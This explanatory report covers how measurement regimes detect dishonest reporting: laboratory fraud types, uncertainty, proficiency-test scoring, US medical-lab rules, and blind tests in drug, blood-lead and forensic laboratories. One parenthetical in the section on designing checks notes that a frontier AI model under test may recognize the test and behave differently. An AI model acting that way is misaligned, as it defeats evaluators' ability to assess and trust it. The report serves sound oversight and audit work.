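# Checking that measurements under a common method are reported honestly: review, inspection, laboratory comparison and remeasurement

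## What a common method leaves unchecked

A common method is a measurement or test procedure that all participants have agreed to use. Countries use common methods to compare their emissions, hospitals use them to make blood results comparable between cities, and regulators use them to hold many firms to one legal limit. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prescribes the methods for testing drinking water. About 6,000 certified laboratories use these methods, and water systems must test for more than 80 contaminants, according to *Promising Techniques Identified to Improve Drinking Water Laboratory Integrity* (2006), a report by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General.

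A common method sets out the steps for getting a number from a sample. It does not ensure that a laboratory followed those steps or reported the number it found, so regimes that rely on common methods have had to add separate checks for both.

### Why agreement holds and honesty may not

Agreeing on a method is mostly a coordination problem, because each participant gains by using what the others use. Suppose two countries can each adopt method A or method B for measuring lead in rivers, and each gets 3 units of benefit if the methods match and nothing if they differ. Once one country has settled on A, the other loses 3 units by choosing B. They may well disagree beforehand over whose existing method to adopt, since the country that switches has to buy new instruments. Once they agree, neither has a reason to change methods, so nobody has to enforce the choice.

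A factory that benefits from using a common method can still gain by misreporting its results. Suppose its permit allows 10 micrograms of lead per liter (µg/L) in the water it discharges, and a reading above the limit costs it $50,000. If the true figure is 10.5, reporting 9.5 saves the factory $50,000, whatever other factories report. The other factories have the same incentive, and if they all misreport, nobody can use the regulator's figures. The common method even makes the lie more valuable, because a reader who might have doubted a figure from an unfamiliar procedure accepts 9.5 when it is attributed to the agreed one.

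A waterworks operator who uses a laboratory's figures to set the chlorine dose wants those figures to be right. Misreporting is more likely where the person who needs a low number pays the person who measures, as is often the case in commercial water testing. The EPA Office of Inspector General described laboratories that feared losing a client over an unwelcome result, and thin profit margins that encouraged them to put volume ahead of care. The extra tests that check calibration and reproducibility can add 10 to 20 percent to the cost of an analysis, so a laboratory can also save money by skipping them and reporting that it ran them.

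### Error, bias and uncertainty

An honest figure can be wrong, and a checker has to know by how much. A hypothetical commercial laboratory, Millbrook, measures lead for the factory. To test itself, Millbrook buys a reference sample known to contain 10.0 µg/L of lead and measures it five times, getting 8.8, 9.6, 9.1, 9.7 and 9.3 µg/L.

The error of a reading is the reading minus the true value, so the first reading has an error of about −1.2. Bias is the part of the error that recurs in the same direction. JCGM (the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which maintains the official vocabulary of measurement) defines it as an estimate of systematic measurement error. Millbrook can estimate it by averaging the five readings, which gives 9.3, and subtracting the reference value. The bias is −0.7, which means Millbrook reads low.

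Measurement uncertainty is the stated range within which the true value is expected to lie. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes it as the doubt about the true value that remains after making a measurement. (The formal definition is still in dispute. JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) records that two working groups failed to agree on adopting the "doubt" wording, so the draft of the next vocabulary keeps an older definition in terms of the spread of plausible values.)

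In Millbrook's case the five readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 0.37. The estimate of the bias is itself a little doubtful, by about 0.16 because it rests on only five readings and by another 0.1, say, because the reference value is not perfect. Millbrook combines the three as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.37² + 0.16² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.4 µg/L

This is the standard uncertainty, which is expressed as a standard deviation. Laboratories usually report the expanded uncertainty, which is the standard uncertainty multiplied by a coverage factor. A factor of 2 gives a range, here ±0.8, that should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time.

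Millbrook measures a sample from the factory at 9.8, adds 0.7 to correct for its bias, and reports 10.5 ± 0.8, a range of 9.7 to 11.3. The limit of 10 lies inside that range, so even though Millbrook has done everything right, it cannot say for certain whether the factory broke the law.

A dishonest laboratory can alter a result within the same range without being detected. Suppose Millbrook reports 9.5 for that sample instead, and a second laboratory with the same uncertainty measures another portion and gets 10.5. The uncertainty of the difference is √(0.8² + 0.8²), about 1.1, so a gap of 1.0 does not prove that either result is wrong. If Millbrook were lower by about 1.0 on all of twenty samples, scatter would be a very unlikely explanation, but the pattern alone would not show whether Millbrook was lying or had forgotten to correct its bias.

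Real tolerances can be much looser than Millbrook's. The European Union's rule for surface water allows an expanded uncertainty of up to half the environmental standard, according to *Terminology in Analytical Measurement* (2023), a guide from Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists. The standard for lead is 7.2 µg/L, so the uncertainty can be as high as 3.6 µg/L. Two laboratories that only just met the rule could differ by about 5 µg/L on the same water, and the difference would not show that either had done anything wrong.

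### Four ways a report goes wrong

Incompetence is the simplest failure. Millbrook never runs the reference sample, so it does not know that it reads low and, without anyone lying, reports 9.8 for water that contains 10.5. The EPA Office of Inspector General reported that when Kentucky inspectors quizzed laboratory analysts during certification visits, several could not tell the presence of coliform bacteria, a basic warning sign in drinking water, from their absence.

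A laboratory's special treatment of a test sample is harder to spot, because every number it reports may be true. An outside body sends Millbrook a test sample in a recognizable bottle. Millbrook gives it to its best analyst, who services the instrument, runs the sample five times and reports the average. Millbrook gets an excellent score, but the next morning a trainee runs the factory's samples once each on an instrument that has drifted. *Review of Proficiency Testing Services for Clinical Laboratories in the United States* (Peterson, Hill and colleagues, 2008) relays anecdotal reports of these habits in medical laboratories, and of laboratories comparing answers before submitting them.

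US law has banned such practices in medical laboratories since the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. The regulation, which FindLaw's *Condition* reproduces as it stood in January 2025, requires the analyst and the laboratory director to sign a statement that they tested the samples in the same manner as patients' specimens. The Wadsworth Center, New York State's public health laboratory, warns that a laboratory can lose its certificate just for discussing results with another laboratory before the deadline. A signature is weak evidence, because a laboratory willing to treat the sample specially may also be willing to sign. Some differences in handling are innocent. Peterson and colleagues point out that test samples usually come in different containers, and that some arrive as a freeze-dried powder that staff must first dissolve, a step patients' blood does not require.

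Selective reporting misleads the regulator by passing on some real measurements and leaving out others. Millbrook measures three bottles from the factory, gets 9.4, 10.8 and 11.1, declares the last two spoiled and reports 9.4. The EPA Office of Inspector General lists a finding by Arizona's inspectors that a laboratory director tore up a result showing coliform bacteria at the request of the water system's operator, then let the operator submit a new sample. The factory can also select before the laboratory is involved, by filling its bottles only on days when the production line is idle.

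Falsification means that the record itself is untrue. Millbrook types in 9.4 without opening the bottle, which the trade calls dry labbing, or changes the time on a file so that a stale sample looks fresh. Arizona's inspectors found one laboratory that had not analyzed 30 percent of its samples. Falsification happens in government laboratories too. E&E News' *Auditors warn USGS labs remain exposed to cheating* reports that an analyst at the US Geological Survey's water laboratory in Colorado falsified thousands of results over more than a year.

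Deliberate and accidental errors often look alike from outside. A bad calibration, for example, produces the same wrong number whether the analyst is careless or dishonest. The EPA Office of Inspector General asked five specialists to list every weak point in the analysis of a drinking-water sample. They listed 272, and judged that 175 could lead to either deliberate or accidental errors, 64 only to deliberate errors, and 31 only to accidental ones.

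Nobody knows how common laboratory fraud is. The Inspector General's fraud unit had 44 laboratory cases in 2004 and 58 in 2005, roughly a third of them involving drinking-water laboratories, but the increase may partly reflect closer scrutiny. The EPA's water office objected that the report had not shown the extent of fraud, and the Inspector General conceded the uncertainty. Arizona, which searched more aggressively than other states, found severe problems at 20 of the roughly 140 laboratories it audited. Those laboratories were seeking certification in Arizona, so the rate may not hold nationally. More tellingly, other states had audited some of the same laboratories under the ordinary rules and reported minimal deficiencies.

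### Five checks and what each can see

Measurement regimes have developed five main checks against these failures:

- In a proficiency test, many laboratories measure the same material, and the organizer scores each against an assigned value, the value taken as correct. In an open test the laboratory knows that it is being tested. In a blind test the item arrives disguised as routine work.
- A key comparison is a formal comparison of measurement standards among national metrology institutes, the bodies at the top of each country's measurement system. It shows whether a microgram in one country agrees with a microgram in another.
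- In expert review, outside specialists examine a submitted report and its supporting records.
- An on-site inspection is a visit in which inspectors examine premises, records, equipment or samples themselves. Under managed access they do so within agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.
- Independent remeasurement is a new measurement of the same thing by a party that does not depend on the reporter.

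The table gives what each check can detect in principle.

| Check | Incompetence | Special treatment | Selective reporting | Falsification | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proficiency test, open | Yes | No, and it invites it | No | Rarely | A laboratory that agrees to measure the sample |
| Proficiency test, blind | Yes | Removes the opportunity | Sometimes | Yes, if the laboratory invents routine results | A genuine-looking client to submit the item |
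| Key comparison | Yes, in national standards | No | No | Rarely | National institutes willing to measure the same item |
| Expert review | Partly | Rarely | If the records include the omitted runs | If the records contradict each other | The report and its supporting records |
| On-site inspection | Yes | If logs show how staff handled the test item | If raw files survive | If raw files survive or staff talk | Premises, staff, equipment and raw files |
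| Independent remeasurement | Yes, beyond the uncertainty | Yes, on ordinary items | If the checker picks what to measure | Yes, beyond the uncertainty | The thing itself, or an unchanged portion of it |

Proficiency testing can miss some incompetence, although its rows are marked "yes" for it. Peterson and colleagues note that organizers of medical proficiency tests often score a laboratory against others that use the same instrument, which hides any bias those instruments share. The test also covers only the analysis, not how the sample was collected or what happened to the result afterward.

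An inspection's findings depend heavily on what the inspectors look for. The EPA treated its certification audit as a best-case assessment of whether a laboratory could perform the method, and most of its regional officers told the EPA Office of Inspector General that fraud fell outside the audit's scope. Arizona's auditors examined the instruments' electronic files and found altered calibration curves that the standard audit would have missed. The Inspector General listed follow-up audits, blind samples, reviews of raw electronic data and split samples, in which two laboratories each measure half of the same sample, among the techniques likely to be highly effective. The list is based on ratings by specialists and officials, not on a trial comparing the techniques.

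### Four questions for whoever designs the checks

Anyone designing a check has to ask who might misreport, what they would gain, what can be measured again, and who can be let in to do it. The order matters, because access is wasted on a check aimed at the wrong party.

At Millbrook the analyst might cheat to save time, the director to keep a client, and the factory to avoid a fine. If only the analyst cheats, the director is the checker's natural ally, and so are the laboratory's own records. If the director is involved, those records lose most of their value: in Arizona one director altered the times of analyses in data that auditors had asked for, and at another visit an analyst was under instructions to fill in old calibration dates while the auditors were in the building. The factory, for its part, fills the bottles. The EPA Office of Inspector General's specialists rated sample collection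 the step most open to abuse, and it lies mainly outside the laboratory's control. (With frontier AI models the list grows by one, since the model under test may recognize the test and behave differently.)

A checker who knows what someone gains by misreporting has a better idea of where to look. An analyst who wants to save time will invent figures for any sample, clean or dirty, so a few blind samples spread over the year have a fair chance of exposing the habit. A factory operating close to a limit of 10 has no reason to alter a reading of 4 but will lower readings of 10.5, so the checker needs to examine the cluster of results just under 10. The size of the gain also determines how large a penalty and how high a chance of detection are needed to deter cheating.

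Remeasurement often depends on a decision made before the first measurement. By the time a dispute starts, the sampled river water has flowed away, and some samples of volatile chemicals degrade within days or when they warm up. A second laboratory can check Millbrook's figure only if somebody split the sample at the riverbank and stored the other half properly. Where nothing physical remains, the check has to rest on records, so the designer should require laboratories to keep the raw instrument files as well as the final report.

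The last question, whom to admit, involves both secrecy and skill. A rival laboratory has the expertise to inspect Millbrook but would also see its client list and prices. A government inspector can promise confidentiality and may have a legal right of entry, but may not know how to read the instrument files. Arizona needed trained technical auditors and $15,000 of software to read them. If Millbrook will let neither in, a regulator can still send it disguised samples through a cooperative client and have another laboratory measure the factory's water.

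## Running a proficiency test among laboratories

Two international standards cover how to run a proficiency test. One, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2023), known as standard 17043, requires the organizer, among other things, to act impartially and keep participants' identities confidential. ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from the international association of accreditation bodies, gave May 31, 2026 as the end of the changeover from the previous edition.

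ISO 13528 covers the statistics of proficiency testing. The current edition, ISO (2022), contains only minor corrections to the 2015 edition, so its methods are essentially those in ISO (2013), the draft of the 2015 edition.

### Preparing and checking the samples

To test how well laboratories measure lead in water, an organizer might dissolve 1 milligram of lead in 100 liters of clean water, making a 10 µg/L solution, and fill 200 half-liter bottles with it.

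Every bottle has to hold the same water, or a laboratory could get a bad score for a difference it did not cause. The organizer usually picks at least ten bottles at random and measures each twice. Differences between the two readings of a bottle show how much the measurement scatters, and any extra spread between bottles is a real difference in the water. By convention, the batch is good enough if the standard deviation between bottles is no more than 0.3 times σ, the standard deviation the organizer will use for scoring.

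The water also has to stay the same until the last laboratory opens its bottle. The organizer can test this by experiment, rely on experience with similar material, or check afterward whether the results drift with the date of reporting. Whole blood is especially difficult to preserve. Peterson and colleagues note that some organizers set shorter deadlines for unstable samples like this. US rules require organizers of medical tests to hold back at least 5 percent of each batch, so that a laboratory with a bad score can request more of the sample and try again.

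### Setting the assigned value

Formulation is the simplest way to set the assigned value. An organizer that adds a known amount of lead to a known amount of water can calculate the concentration without relying on a measurement of the finished sample. The calculation is correct only if the water contained no lead to begin with and none was lost afterward. Glass, for example, absorbs mercury compounds, so a glass bottle can lower the concentration of the sample inside it. Formulation suits water better than soil. As ISO points out, a pure chemical added to a natural material is often easier to extract than the same chemical occurring naturally, so a laboratory that struggles with real soil may do well on the test.

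When the amount of a substance in the test material is unknown, as with water from a polluted river, a reference laboratory can measure it by comparing the test bottles with a certified reference material, whose certificate states its value and uncertainty. Suppose the certified value is 12.0 µg/L and the test bottles read 2.0 µg/L lower on average. The assigned value is then 12.0 − 2.0 = 10.0 µg/L. If the instrument reads everything 0.5 µg/L too low, the error cancels out because it affects both materials equally. If the standard uncertainty is 0.2 µg/L for the certified value and 0.15 µg/L for the difference, the assigned value has a standard uncertainty of √(0.2² + 0.15²) = 0.25 µg/L, or an expanded uncertainty of 0.5 µg/L. The drawback is that every participant's score depends on one laboratory's work.

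The organizer can also send out the certified material itself, but this is expensive. Manufacturers often process such materials so heavily to preserve them that they no longer behave like ordinary samples. Participants may also recognize the material and look up its certified value.

A consensus value is an average of laboratories' results. Some organizers take it from a small group of expert laboratories, which may all be wrong in the same direction. Others use the median of the participants' results, or another average that a few extreme results cannot shift much. Using participants' results costs almost nothing and needs no reference material. It is particularly useful where the method defines the quantity, such as the amount of metal that a prescribed treatment leaches out of soil, because no true amount exists apart from the procedure.

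Setting the assigned value by consensus among participants works badly in small groups. Kuselman and Fajgelj (2010), in *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, recommend certified reference materials for tests with fewer than 30 participants. ISO generally prefers to set the assigned value independently of the participants, but it also permits consensus.

### When most participants share a bias

Suppose 40 laboratories measure water that contains 10.0 µg/L of lead. Thirty of them use the same faulty calibration solution and get results around 7.0, while the other ten get results around 10.0. If results within each group have a standard deviation of 0.5, the median of all 40 will be about 7.2. With this median as the assigned value and σ at 1.0, a laboratory that reports the correct 10.0 is 2.8σ from the assigned value and receives a warning, while one that reports 7.0 gets an excellent score.

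The statistics give little sign of the error. ISO estimates the standard uncertainty of a consensus value as 1.25 times the standard deviation of the results, calculated so that outliers have little effect, divided by the square root of the number of participants. Here it is roughly 0.2 µg/L, although the consensus value is wrong by 2.8 µg/L. The formula measures only the scatter of the results, which a shared error does not increase.

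An organizer who plots the results would see two clusters and could ask what distinguishes them. If all 40 laboratories had used the faulty solution, there would be only one cluster, and the plot would not reveal the error. The organizer can guard against this by comparing the consensus with an independent value, such as the amount of lead added to the water, and investigating any difference greater than twice its standard uncertainty.

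Scoring medical laboratories only against their "peer group", the users of the same instrument, carries the same risk. Peterson and colleagues describe two cases from New York State's program. In one, scoring by peer group would have hidden a problem with a manufacturer's reagent. In the other, comparing results with the average of all participants exposed faulty calibration materials from another manufacturer.

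Organizers use peer groups because test samples are often processed serum with added chemicals, and some instruments respond to it differently from fresh blood, which is known as a matrix effect. In one study by the College of American Pathologists (CAP), a major organizer of medical proficiency tests, the test material did not behave like fresh frozen serum in three of five tests for tumor markers. A laboratory could therefore get a wrong answer on the test sample and right answers for its patients. However, another study of CAP's tests suggests that matrix effects only partly justify using peer groups. Across eleven routine blood chemistry measurements, nearly 80 percent of the variation between laboratories came from calibration errors in the peer groups rather than matrix effects.

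### Collecting and scoring the results

The organizer sends out the bottles with a deadline and asks the laboratories to measure them and report the results as they would for routine samples. When the results come back, the organizer first looks for obvious blunders, such as a figure in the wrong units, and leaves them out of any consensus value. A laboratory still gets a score if the organizer drops its result as an outlier.

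The usual score is the z-score:

z = (x − assigned value) / σ

In this formula, x is the reported result and σ is the spread the organizer expects among competent laboratories. A z between −2 and 2 is acceptable. If the absolute value of z is between 2 and 3, the result is questionable and the laboratory should check its procedure. If it is 3 or more, the result is unacceptable and the laboratory should take corrective action. If competent laboratories' results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, about 5 percent will fall outside ±2 by chance, but only about 0.3 percent will fall outside ±3. A competent laboratory that measures 20 metals in one round should therefore expect about one result outside ±2.

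The En number compares the same difference with the uncertainties that the laboratory and the organizer have stated:

En = (x − assigned value) / √(U(x)² + U(assigned value)²)

Each U is an expanded uncertainty. A result passes if En lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a laboratory called Fenton measures the water with an assigned value of 10.0 µg/L and reports 12.5 with an expanded uncertainty of 1.0. The assigned value has an expanded uncertainty of 0.5, and σ is 1.0. Then:

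z = (12.5 − 10.0) / 1.0 = 2.5

En = (12.5 − 10.0) / √(1.0² + 0.5²) = 2.5 / 1.12 = 2.2

Fenton's z is questionable, but its En is a clear failure, because the two scores judge the error against different standards. For z, the organizer decides how large an error is tolerable, and an error of 2.5 is large but not extreme. For En, the standard comes mostly from the laboratory's own stated uncertainty. Fenton said that the true value was very probably between 11.5 and 13.5, and it was not, even after allowing for the uncertainty of the assigned value. Either Fenton made an error it does not know about or it overestimated how well it can measure.

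Other hypothetical results for the same water show how each score can mislead on its own.

| Result (µg/L) | Laboratory's expanded uncertainty | z | En |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 1.0 | 2.5, questionable | 2.2, failed |
| 12.5 | 3.0 | 2.5, questionable | 0.8, passed |
| 10.8 | 0.3 | 0.8, acceptable | 1.4, failed |
| 9.3 | 0.8 | −0.7, acceptable | −0.7, passed |

A laboratory can pass on En by claiming a large uncertainty, as the second row shows. ISO therefore advises counting a pass as success only if the uncertainties are valid and the error is small enough for the laboratory's customers. The result of 10.8 in the third row is closer to the assigned value than either result of 12.5, but it fails because the laboratory claimed too small an uncertainty.

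The last row shows Millbrook's results in a round where it forgot to correct for its bias of −0.7. It passes on both scores, although that bias is large enough to hide the factory's illegal discharge. A single round is too coarse to detect an error of that size. But if Millbrook's z-scores stay near −0.7 round after round, the organizer or Millbrook can spot the pattern.

A laboratory's z score depends heavily on the choice of σ. A regulator or a panel of experts can set σ according to what the results are for, or organizers can take it from earlier rounds or a general model. The Horwitz curve, a widely used model based on past comparisons of chemical methods, predicts a standard deviation of 22 percent for very dilute substances. At 10 µg/L this gives a σ of 2.2 µg/L, which lowers Fenton's z from a questionable 2.5 to a satisfactory 1.1.

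An organizer can also calculate σ from the spread of results in the same round, but then about the same share of laboratories will pass whether the group as a whole measures well or badly. With only 20 participants, the calculated σ can be off by about 30 percent.

Uncertainty in the assigned value can also produce a bad score. ISO lets organizers ignore it if the standard uncertainty is less than 0.3σ. Here it is 0.25σ, just under the limit. Otherwise, they can combine it with σ in the denominator. For Fenton, this would lower the score only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.5 / √(1.0² + 0.25²) = 2.4.

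The organizer then sends each laboratory its score, and a laboratory that did badly has to find out why. It may check the instrument's calibration, look for copying errors, or remeasure what is left of the sample. Finding the cause is harder if the report arrives late. Peterson and colleagues mention waits of up to 60 days, and anecdotal reports that laboratories had to analyze the next round's samples before seeing the last round's results.

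### What US law requires of medical laboratories

In the United States, the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) require these tests for medical laboratories that perform anything beyond the simplest procedures. For most of the substances the rules cover, an organizer must hold at least three rounds a year with five samples in each. A laboratory must get at least four of the five right (80 percent) to pass. The pass mark for blood transfusion testing is 100 percent. The organizer reports the scores to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that administers the rules.

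The 80 percent pass mark is fairly lenient. A laboratory that gets one sample in ten wrong, at random, will still pass about 92 percent of rounds, and one that gets one in five wrong will pass about 74 percent. Laboratories can also receive full marks for a sample if the participants disagree too much for the organizer to set a target.

A laboratory does not usually lose its certificate for failing a single round. CMS treats participation as unsuccessful when a laboratory fails on the same substance in two rounds in a row, or in two out of three. The laboratory that gets one sample in five wrong has roughly a one-in-six chance of failing two rounds in a given year. The first time participation is unsuccessful, CMS may order only staff training or technical help. In more serious cases it can stop the laboratory from performing the test or suspend its certificate. Peterson and colleagues say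 that accreditation assessors often begin by looking at one or two years of proficiency test results, and are likely to want records showing that the laboratory seriously investigated any poor ones.

The penalties for cheating are much harsher than those for failing. A laboratory must not send its test samples to another laboratory for any analysis it is certified to do itself, and CMS can revoke its certificate for at least a year if it finds the laboratory did so intentionally. In *Wade Pediatrics v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2009), a federal appeals court upheld the revocation of the laboratory certificate of a children's clinic that had sent its test samples to another laboratory. The government had to prove only that the clinic meant to send the samples, not that it knew it was breaking the law.

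The ban on sending test samples to another laboratory can conflict with the rule that laboratories must treat test samples like patients' specimens. Some laboratories routinely send unusual specimens elsewhere for confirmation, and one that did the same with a test sample would be following the rule but breaking the ban. Until 2012 the law required CMS to revoke a laboratory's certificate for any intentional referral. Congress then allowed the agency to impose a lesser penalty.

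Most American laboratories do not have to take part in proficiency testing. In *The Quality of Proficiency Testing*, Westgard (2008) counted about 193,000 registered laboratories. Of these, 157,000 were exempt and performed only simple "waived" tests (such as some blood glucose checks) or certain microscope examinations.

### Does taking part improve routine work?

Laboratories get better at proficiency tests. Peterson and colleagues cite data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showing that results for most substances improved between 1994 and 2005. An analysis of CAP's programs found that laboratories improved quickly in their first three or four years and more slowly after that.

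These gains need not mean that patients get more accurate results. Staff may have learned how to handle the samples and fill in the forms, or organizers may have improved the materials. Some weak laboratories stopped offering tests they kept failing, which raises the average score without improving any remaining laboratory. The slow improvement after the first few years looks more like real progress than growing familiarity with the test procedure, but the departure of weak laboratories could also have produced it.

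In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, tried to separate some of these effects. According to Westgard, it accepted that the share of all laboratories without a failure had risen from about 88 percent in 1998 to 93 percent in 2003. But among the laboratories CAP inspected, which were mostly in hospitals, the share with failures rose from 4.1 percent in 1999 to 6.8 percent in 2003. The office suspected that doctors' offices appeared to improve partly because problem laboratories had dropped out of the inspected group. Westgard worries that such laboratories have moved into waived testing, where hardly anyone checks them.

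The best evidence that proficiency testing helps comes from what laboratories did after failing. In one CAP study, laboratory directors investigated repeated unacceptable results, and in half of the investigations they found and corrected a technical problem, such as one with an instrument or a method. Only 4.4 percent of the failures were due to the test's format or materials. Correcting an instrument should help every patient whose blood is tested on it. But the directors reported these findings themselves, and nobody measured the error rate on patients' samples before and after the corrections.

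Peterson and colleagues found no study that clearly showed such a reduction in routine errors. They recommended following the same laboratories for several years and comparing their test scores with their mistakes on patients' samples. Until somebody does that, the case for a general improvement rests on plausible mechanisms and professional experience.

Special treatment of test samples also makes open tests weaker evidence about routine work. Thompson, Ellison and Wood (2006), in *The International Harmonized Protocol for the Proficiency Testing of Analytical Chemistry Laboratories*, note that participants generally know which samples are tests. The Association of Public Health Laboratories (APHL) held focus groups with 60 laboratory staff in 2011, and several supervisors admitted that test samples got extra care.

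### What it costs

APHL's *Use and Perceived Value of Proficiency Testing In the Clinical Laboratory* (2012) reports that cost and staff time were the main administrative complaints in those focus groups. Organizers sell the samples in modules, so a laboratory that needs samples for only one substance may have to buy a whole module. A year's subscription to a module of common tests typically costs a few hundred dollars.

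Labor can easily cost more than the samples. Suppose a laboratory pays $300 a year for a module with three rounds, and each round takes five hours of staff time to log the samples, measure them, check the entries and file the paperwork. At $40 an hour, the labor costs $600, for a total of $900. Peterson and colleagues put the number of participating US laboratories at about 30,000, so one such module each would cost $27 million a year, and most laboratories need several.

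For a laboratory that earns money from a test, proficiency testing still costs little compared with losing permission to perform the test. One participant from a doctor's office told APHL that a week of performing a test without reimbursement could cost more than a year of proficiency testing for it. Most participants thought the benefits outweighed the staff time. The burden is heavier in small laboratories. A few supervisors there said that the extra reporting took time from routine testing when they were already short of staff, and that rushing patients' samples to finish the proficiency test could harm the patients.

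## Testing laboratories without their knowledge

In an open test, Millbrook can measure the test bottle five times and report the average, which varies less than half as much as the single readings the factory gets. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* lists this averaging among the weaknesses of open tests. In a blind test, Millbrook could not single out the test bottle for repeated measurement because it would not know which bottle it was.

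### Building a blind test

To send Millbrook a disguised bottle containing 10.0 µg/L of lead, a regulator first needs a plausible sender, such as a waterworks that already buys lead tests from Millbrook. The organizer of an open test can mail the same parcel to every laboratory, but a blind test requires recruiting a sender for each one and trusting it to keep the secret. Mejia, Cuellar and Salyards (2020) warn in *Implementing blind proficiency testing in forensic laboratories* that police officers may tip off friends on the laboratory staff. The request must also suit the sender, because crime laboratory examiners know which drugs usually come from which neighborhoods and which officers make only large seizures.

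The packaging and paperwork of a blind test sample must match what the laboratory normally receives from that sender. If real forms arrive with messy handwriting and spelling mistakes, the false one needs them too. The contents must also be realistic, because an analyst might notice that purified water with added lead lacks the minerals in tap water. Someone therefore has to study what each laboratory normally receives, which isn't necessary for an open test, where every laboratory can get the same bottle and form.

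Someone outside the testing staff keeps a secret record of each sample's false identity and correct answer. This takes more work than keeping a list of assigned values, because the organizer has to track each sample through the laboratory without marking it as a test. Some laboratories' computer systems cannot flag a sample for quality staff without also showing the flag to analysts.

Finally, the organizer must withdraw the false result before anyone acts on it. A false reading for lead could trigger a public warning, and a false crime report could reach a prosecutor. In a trial of blind tests for DNA laboratories, Peterson and Gaensslen (2001), in *Developing Criteria for Model External DNA Proficiency Testing*, asked each laboratory to certify that it had deleted the volunteers' DNA profiles from its database. Their advisory panel recommended leaving the written records in place, because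 removing them could damage the laboratory's record of who had handled which evidence. Open tests rarely need these steps, because everyone knows the results do not come from real cases.

Peterson and Gaensslen put the cost of one blind DNA test at $3,120, before fringe benefits. Making the evidence accounted for only $500. The rest was $1,220 for seven days of professional time, $1,200 for travel, and $200 for supplies and communications. They estimated that a blind test would cost 7 to 50 times as much as an open one, depending on the assumptions.

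### The same samples sent both ways

LaMotte and colleagues (1977) made one of the first direct comparisons of open and blind samples, in two trials of urine drug testing in 1973 and 1975. The trials covered 24 and 10 laboratories, according to Mejia and colleagues. As Peterson and Gaensslen summarize it, each laboratory received one set of samples openly and an identical set through doctors or hospital administrators, disguised as patients' specimens. Wherever the researchers could compare the two, the laboratories detected a larger share of the drugs in the open samples. False positives, where a laboratory reports a drug that is not there, were more common in the blind samples in the first trial but less common in the second.

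Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) followed 13 drug-testing laboratories from 1973 to 1981, sending each 100 blind samples a year. The laboratories gave fewer correct answers and missed more drugs than in the open tests run by the Centers for Disease Control. Their blind results did not improve significantly, even though better methods became available. This comparison of blind and open results is looser than LaMotte's, because the open results covered only 1979 to 1981.

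Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. If a client does not specify a method, a laboratory may choose a cheaper, less sensitive one and miss a drug that it would have found in an open test. The blind result still fairly reflects what clients receive, but the appropriate response is a better order form rather than a penalty.

Parsons, Reilly and colleagues ran a larger comparison, reported in *Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (2001). They disguised portions of up to 72 batches of blood as patients' specimens and sent them to up to 42 certified laboratories, which also received portions of the same batches in the normal open test. A result was acceptable if it was within 4 micrograms per deciliter or 10 percent of the target, whichever was greater. Of the blind results, 17.7 percent were unacceptable, compared with 4.5 percent of the open ones.

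In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories performed significantly differently on blind and open samples. Seven passed on the open samples but scored below the 80 percent pass mark on the blind ones, and two of those had discrepancies large enough to warrant further investigation. Parsons and colleagues concluded that about 60 percent of laboratories made special efforts on open samples, but that in most cases the differences were clinically insignificant and unlikely to change whether a laboratory passed overall.

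That judgment is reasonable for the typical laboratory, but a regulator is looking for the exceptions. The open test passed seven laboratories that the blind test would have failed. The difference in average error rates also matters, because if errors fell at random, a laboratory with the open error rate would fail about 2 percent of five-sample rounds, and one with the blind rate would fail about 22 percent.

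Other comparisons have found much smaller gaps. The table gives the share of results that were correct or acceptable. The figures for drugs and HIV come from Peterson and Gaensslen's review.

| Test | Open | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs in urine, Centers for Disease Control, 1973–1980 | 100% | 36–60% |
| Drugs in urine, American Association for Clinical Chemistry, 1987 (open) and 1989 (blind) | 99.2% | 97% |
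| HIV, US Army, 1988 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Lead in blood, Parsons and colleagues, 2001 | 95.5% | 82.3% |

Peterson and Gaensslen attribute the improvement since the late 1980s to better technology and higher standards, though they note that some studies were too small to detect a difference. The blood lead results do not fit that trend. This may be because drug and HIV tests give a yes-or-no result, which a good modern instrument gets right with or without special care. A blood lead test measures a concentration that has to be right to within a few units, so a fresh calibration or an extra reading helps more.

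### Blind tests in crime laboratories

After Congress passed a law on DNA testing in 1994, the US Department of Justice paid for Peterson and Gaensslen's study of whether a national blind testing program was feasible. They prepared 15 fictitious cases, using blood and semen from volunteers, and submitted them through police forces or through other laboratories that did not test DNA. The target laboratories had agreed that they could be tested, but did not know whether or when it would happen.

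A laboratory examiner recognized one of the first ten cases as a test because the times written on the packaging did not agree and the smears on the slides did not follow local practice. Two more were never completed. In one of these, the laboratory asked for a sample of the victim's blood, and the police argued with it instead of telling the researchers. In the second round, a police officer who was supposed to be cooperating told the laboratory about the plan. Some test cases took more than 16 months, long enough for a careless analyst to have worked on many real cases.

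The laboratories gave the right answer in every completed case, but there were too few cases to show much about how often laboratories make mistakes. The advisory panel decided that a national program was possible but not practical. Testing 150 laboratories once a year would have cost between $220,000 and $1.51 million, and some members doubted that there was a serious problem to solve. The panel recommended deferring blind tests and first trying stricter outside audits of past cases.

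The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves mainly the city's police, avoided many of these difficulties by running its own program from 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe the program in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. A quality division, separate from the testing sections, makes up the cases and keeps the correct answers. For a drunk-driving case, its staff invent a driver with an online name generator, pick a Houston address from a map and get a real case number from the police records system. They buy blood with a known alcohol content, remove the vendor's label and seal the tubes in an ordinary police kit.

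The kit then goes to the police property room, which gives it a barcode like any other kit. If a case needs a separate request for analysis, the quality division submits it in the name of an officer who has agreed. The division tells the officer afterward, so that the officer doesn't deny making the request if an analyst calls. To keep false evidence out of national databases, the center put staff members' fingerprints into the local database under false names and limited those cases to property and nonviolent crimes, for which examiners search only the local database.

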